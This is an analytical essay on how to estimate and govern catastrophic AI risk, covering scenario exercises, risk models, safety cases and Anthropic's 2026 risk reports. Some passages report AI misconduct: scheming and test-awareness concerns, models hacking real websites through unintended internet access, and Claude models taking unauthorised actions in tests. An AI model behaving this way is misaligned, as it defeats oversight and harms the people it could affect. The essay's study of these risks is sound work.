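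They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Imagining more catastrophes can shrink the last category but never empty it. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional attack, such as a car bomb that explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate the losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

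Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a permanent cycle for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, specifying the people, machines, actions and places. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate how likely the story is in a given period and how large the losses would be.
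3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for any real events that occur.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into a new figure for the known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle begins again.

The expected yearly loss from one type of catastrophe is its yearly frequency λ multiplied by its average loss ξ. Let π be the chance that an analyst would have thought of it without the exercise. On average, an analyst who skips the exercise misjudges the loss by

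(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

A hypothetical catastrophe that happens on average once in 200 years and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. If analysts had a 1 in 4 chance of thinking of it, their estimates would be too low by an average of $150 million a year.

The writers and the underwriters work separately so that a frightening story does not automatically receive a high probability. The exercise can therefore calm fears as well as raise them. It can also show where someone could have intervened, such as by monitoring requests for toxic molecules. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) urged the US government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks.

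The procedure has limits, several of which Carpenter and colleagues list themselves. Speculators may become overconfident about what they have not yet imagined. The model treats catastrophes as independent, but they may come in clusters. A misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from its developers', might favour actions that people had not foreseen, so the agency might have to keep some stories secret. Nobody can check the underwriters' estimates without a real catastrophe. The mathematics allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average to zero, which they will not do if all the underwriters share a blind spot.

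The mathematics also assumes that the average loss is finite. This is the third condition, that harm is bounded, and it is hard to apply to human extinction. Insurers' estimates of the largest losses may also be unreliable. As Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. An underwriter can still estimate such a loss, but without the incentive to be accurate that comes from having to pay for mistakes.

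### Building a risk model anyway

Researchers who build quantitative models reply that engineers have estimated the risk of unfamiliar disasters before. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them. It argues that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and shows which steps an attacker would find hardest. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would add firm guarantees for events that society would never accept and use probabilities for the rest.

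Wisakanto and colleagues partly address the problem of unlisted hazards by starting from a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect, then working through the categories and their combinations. This should find hazards that a group of experts would miss in informal discussion, but it cannot show that the classification is complete.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has applied this kind of modelling to cyberattacks, using a method that Jackson and colleagues describe. The modellers choose a type of attacker, target and method, and split the attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They estimate from past incidents how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, then judge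 how an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, would change these figures. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the annual damage, producing a range of results.

SaferAI found that AI increased the danger across the types of attack it modelled. In some cases AI gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

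The width of the final range depends heavily on one assumption. A simplified model of ransomware, in which criminals use AI to help them lock a victim's data and demand payment, illustrates this. The figures are invented, and the experts are 90% sure that each true value lies between its low and high figures.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
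| Chance of breaking in | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of then locking important data | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $4 million | $8 million | $16 million |

Multiplying the middle figures gives $80 million a year. If the experts' five errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel out, and on standard assumptions the 90% range for the total runs from about $17 million to $380 million. If the errors are all in the same direction, the range runs from $2.5 million to $2.6 billion. With a limit of $500 million a year, the risk looks acceptable in the first case and may be far too high in the second.

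Most current models assume that the errors are unrelated, and Jackson and colleagues say that modellers can rarely justify this. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Describing these connections would require more estimates, each with its own uncertainty. Asking the experts directly for the annual damage might be quicker and give an answer that is no worse. But if two experts then differed by a factor of a thousand, nobody would know why, whereas the table shows where they disagree.

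Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. The workshop did not resolve the two problems that matter most for residual risk. The first is that modellers can study only a few scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but the company needs an upper bound to show that a system is safe. Coverage of scenarios is incomplete even for cyberattacks, and it is worse for loss of control over an AI system, which has no historical precedent.

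The second is validation. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, and the model is meant to help avoid the events that would test it. Researchers can test parts of the model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a set task. But as criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will find it harder to establish how dangerous attacks would be without it. Using language models as experts adds another difficulty, because they would help to judge how dangerous systems like themselves are.

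### Making the developer prove safety

If estimates are this uncertain, it matters a great deal who has to produce them. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues proposed that before proceeding, developers of high-risk AI would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence could include the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

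The usual way to present such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a claim about a particular system in a particular setting into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A good safety case also states its assumptions and what would prove it wrong, so that reviewers know where to challenge it.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), from Google DeepMind, outlines a safety case that a model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The argument is that a successful schemer would need to evade oversight and understand its own situation. As evidence, the paper reports that the model fails five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second. A reviewer would ask whether the model was trying its best, and whether a schemer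 could succeed without these abilities. These questions return to the concerns about missed abilities and unlisted routes to harm, but the developer now has to answer them.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer can determine whether a model is released. In the ransomware example, suppose that a regulator sets the limit at $500 million a year and that nobody can establish whether the errors are related. If the regulator has to prove that the risk is above the limit, it will fail, and the developer can release the model. With the same poor estimate, a developer who has to prove that the risk is below the limit will also fail, and the model will stay in the laboratory. Affirmative safety therefore changes the default outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, which is also the aim of the stronger forms of the precautionary principle.

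However, as long as "safe" means "below a risk threshold", the developer still needs a risk estimate. If nobody can produce a good one, the regulator must either forbid the system indefinitely or accept weaker proof. The developer can avoid estimating how many criminals there are or what they want by arguing that the model is incapable of causing the harm. This argument is convincing for a weak model, but the developer can't use it once the model has the dangerous ability. The developer must then rely on safeguards and estimate how often they fail. Even an inability argument may contain an unnoticed flaw, which limits how much confidence it can give.

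Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and quantitative models as complementary. The model would supply probabilities and routes to harm as evidence, and the safety case would organise them into an argument about whether to release the system. This division of labour is reasonable and makes residual risk analysis feasible for the hazards that someone has modelled. But they point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every possible risk. A reviewer can more easily find a gap in the argument for a stated claim than notice that a claim is missing. Combining the two methods therefore does little to meet the first condition, that the hazards can be listed.

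### Safety margins and policies for many futures

Engineers who distrust an estimate often add a safety margin. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act, applies this practice to the most capable models. A company that signs it must define in advance when a risk is acceptable, and must apply that criterion with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. For example, if a company thinks a model could give dangerous help with hacking once it scores 60% on some test, it might act at 45%.

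The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin but lets the company choose its size. A bridge builder can choose a margin by loading beams until they break, but an AI developer has much less evidence for choosing one. In the ransomware example, a fivefold margin would require the middle estimate to be below $100 million. A model with a middle estimate of $80 million would pass, even though the damage could be $2.6 billion if the experts' errors were all in the same direction. A margin helps with uncertain probabilities if the developer has some idea how wrong they might be, but it gives no protection against a hazard the developer hasn't listed.

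Another approach is to choose a policy that works tolerably well in many possible futures, without first deciding which future is likely. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a version called robust decision making for problems such as climate and water planning. They test each policy against many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result any policy could have achieved in the same future.

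Suppose a developer can publish a model for anyone to download, offer it only through its own servers, or hold it back. The table gives the net benefit to society in billions of dollars, again with invented figures.

| | Defenders adapt quickly | Attackers gain a little | Attackers gain a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish for download | 10 | 2 | −50 | 50 |
| Offer through servers | 8 | 4 | −5 | 5 |
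| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The largest regret for offering the model through servers is 5, because in the worst future that policy loses 5 and holding the model back would have lost nothing. This is the smallest of the three policies' largest regrets, so the rule favours servers without using any probabilities. The maximin rule would hold the model back, because it depends only on the worst outcome of each policy. Offering the model through servers does well here because the developer can withdraw it when attacks begin, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

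Comparisons like this require less accuracy from a risk model. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. A developer can act on the ranking without knowing which figure is right.

The method still depends on the other conditions. If the worst future cost $500 billion even with the model kept on the developer's servers, the largest regret from that option would be $500 billion, and holding back would be the better choice. The answer therefore changes with the size of the worst harm, and the analysis can include only futures that someone has thought of. A policy that relies on withdrawing the model also needs a warning early enough to act on, which a single sudden catastrophe would not give.

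## The 2026 risk reports and the weighing of catastrophe against benefits

### Anthropic drops its limit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The rule had the same form as a pump maker's, but it gave no figure for the acceptable risk.

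Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed this promise. Anthropic instead committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risk that remains after its safeguards and giving its reasons for continuing. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could now report that the risk from the whole industry was unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Anthropic kept some firm commitments, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stricter ones, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry.

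Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic paused to build better safeguards and its competitors did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old thresholds triggered such expensive measures that the company had an incentive not to admit a model had crossed one.

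This argument makes it important to know which risk a company is measuring. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, any of which a terrorist could use, and together the models create a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another and the chance is still 2%, so all five companies can honestly report a marginal risk of zero. Anthropic's reports therefore also cover absolute risk, which the company defines as the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. When a decision to continue rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report.

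Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, at first disliked the new policy. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because announcing a high risk while carrying on would cause less alarm than a pause. They also thought other companies might weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and mostly decide what to redact. They argued that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

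They came to partly approve because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor did not match them, and using this escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the reports' coverage of models used only inside the company, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

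OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept a condition for release in their 2025 frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with a "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before an external launch. Neither company says what probability of harm would block a release. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

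### The February report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated four threats. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Main grounds for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it, for example by altering safety research | No sign of dangerous, consistent goals; monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
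| AI automates research and rapidly speeds up a field | The model is far from able to do this fully | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters, access controls and security | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new weapons, far deadlier than COVID-19 | The model is not yet capable enough to help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

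The ratings have no numbers. A reader might consider yearly chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million both very low, but for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, the first means 10,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 10. Anthropic said it sometimes made rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasoned informally. With so little evidence, describing the risk in words may be more honest than giving a figure, but nobody can add up verbal ratings or compare them with a numerical limit.

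Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It counted as benefits only what it could contribute beyond the rest of the industry. These included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits on some subscriptions, and research connectors that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Anthropic also developed safety techniques and made them cheap enough for competitors to copy, published evidence about AI's dangers, and advised governments. It believed that governments listened partly because it built some of the world's most capable models.

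Anthropic sensibly left out the general benefits of AI, since most of them would arrive without the company. But a company that counts only the benefits it adds should also count all the risk it adds, including any caused by speeding up its competitors. Anthropic acknowledged that others might copy its models or learn from them, and that its success attracted investment to the field. It could not say whether this acceleration raised or lowered the overall risk, and called it a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings. Its weighing of risks against benefits therefore had no estimate for what may be its largest contribution to risk.

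Anthropic gave no estimate for the benefits either. Several of them depend on other companies adopting its methods or on governments taking its advice, and it is hard to know what either would have done otherwise. Anthropic said that its argument would have to rely more on the benefits if the risks rose. In February it relied on them very little, because a modest benefit is enough to justify a low risk.

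METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked two of the four ratings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined a separate document, dated 11 February, that set out the sabotage argument. METR agreed the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when the model noticed it was being tested. METR also found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and saw little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unsupervised.

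METR was more critical of Anthropic's rating for automated research, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if the report had been its only evidence, but it accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests.

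For both ratings, some of METR's confidence came from events after the model's release. It said it would have been less sure about sabotage if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have this evidence, and by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a few weeks without failure provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

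### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. It replaced "sabotage" with the broader heading of misalignment in high-stakes settings and raised this risk from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that models had recently misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty. Senior staff had argued on both sides.

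Anthropic allowed for the chance that its safety argument was wrong by raising its risk rating one word on a verbal scale, so outsiders can't tell how large the allowance was. Ord and colleagues similarly advise adding the chance that a safety argument is wrong to the calculated risk.

The more serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block requests that could help someone make one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often not well enough to stop even a low-skilled attacker. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so there were no alerts.

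After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another Claude model search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to elicit dangerous answers, and 62 came from neither. Employees read the 62, plus 30 of those from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but it revised its February rating from very low to low because that assessment had not considered the contractor platforms.

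Everyone at Anthropic knew about biological weapons, and the filters existed to prevent them, but nobody had thought of a place where the filters weren't running. An unknown unknown can be this mundane. Neither more research on the hazard nor better estimates of how often the filters failed would have revealed the gap. Even if tests had correctly shown that the filters stopped 99 attempts in 100, that figure would not have applied to the 133 million conversations they did not check.

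Anthropic rightly inferred that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report described a second failure, in which a few contractors obtained a digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

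The disclosure also counts in favour of the method. Anthropic had published a rating and its reasons, so it had something specific to correct, and it did so within six months. A company that had only called its model safe could have repaired the setting and said nothing. Anthropic said it was partly trying to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. The correction was useful because nobody appears to have exploited the gap in the meantime.

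In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the openness of Anthropic's report reassuring but doubted its list of threats. The report analysed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe and argued that these were enough to judge the whole risk. Mowshowitz replied that dealing with eight anticipated dangers is weak evidence about the next one. Anthropic had also failed to notice that one of its tests had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. It found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests.

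Anthropic had also changed some of its thresholds between the reports. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covered AI that could substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said that its models might already give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The change weakens the protection that comes from fixing a criterion in advance, though there may be good reasons for it, since "significantly help" is vague.

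Outside reviewers could counter this, but so far they have worked largely on Anthropic's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the August misalignment rating using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

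### Who gains and who bears the risk

Like the farmer at Kalkar, most of the people whom an engineered virus would kill never chose the risk, and many of them will never use Claude. But the farmer could at least hold an elected parliament responsible for the decision, whereas Anthropic both weighs Claude's risks and earns the revenue from it. This is a problem even if Anthropic's judgement is good. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that governments should be able to block dangerous models, despite the many difficulties, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits on the public's behalf. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the US government such a power.

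The period over which a company counts risks and benefits also matters. As Mowshowitz notes, the August report's misalignment rating covers only risks from present models, including the ways they might corrupt later ones. The benefits in the February report came largely from Anthropic's position at the frontier, and the company expected them to grow as AI improved. Staying at the frontier means building stronger models, which creates future risks as well as benefits, and a rating of present models mostly leaves those risks out. A company could therefore rate the current risk as low in every report while the path as a whole was dangerous, as in the ruin argument.

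### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to weigh AI's benefits against the risk of human extinction, assuming that both can be estimated. In the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that it runs. Society chooses how many years to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

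If running AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones starts from a value of about six times. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable relative to consumption. Eventually the ratio reaches ten, and they should stop running AI.

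How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth.

| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption, relative to the start | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
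| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The dangers and the growth rate are the same in every row, but changing one assumption about the value of money moves the acceptable chance of extinction from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 40. When γ is 2, unlike when it is 1, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is at the start, so it could not justify a one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7. How people save or buy insurance gives some evidence about γ, but nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times today's.

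Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose their value as extra purchases do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compared building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, giving them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy as long as

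(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom did not recommend accepting such odds when waiting could improve them. Under many of the assumptions that he tried, the best course was to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Doubts about the benefit weaken this argument less than one might expect. Even if superintelligence had only a 1 in 10 chance of extending lives and otherwise left them unchanged, the break-even risk would be about 77%. The result depends much more on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considered only people who already exist, while Kent's strictest limit for the collider also counted future generations. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight will reject a gamble that risks all of them to benefit people alive today. The comparison with surgery also assumes a single patient. An 80-year-old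 has much more reason to accept the operation than a 20-year-old, and with superintelligence neither can refuse it alone.

The fourth condition can therefore fail even when the other estimates are available. Choosing γ and deciding whether future people count are partly moral judgements, and no test of a model will settle them.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic has sometimes held back without any calculation of this kind. It had already paused some training in 2026 in response to known failures, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests that ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to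 its old job.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, described the next delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He still considered a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that AI's risks could never be zero but that the right choices could make them very small.

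This was precaution in the ordinary sense. It revived part of the rule that Anthropic had dropped in February, because the company was again waiting for its safeguards to reach a standard, although this time it had not promised to. Outsiders could not easily check how much the company was giving up. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which reproduced the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

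Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research would continue during that time. The estimate does not measure improvements in the next model's security and alignment, which were Anthropic's main aim for the delay. The forecasters expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to develop the next. They predicted that this wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.
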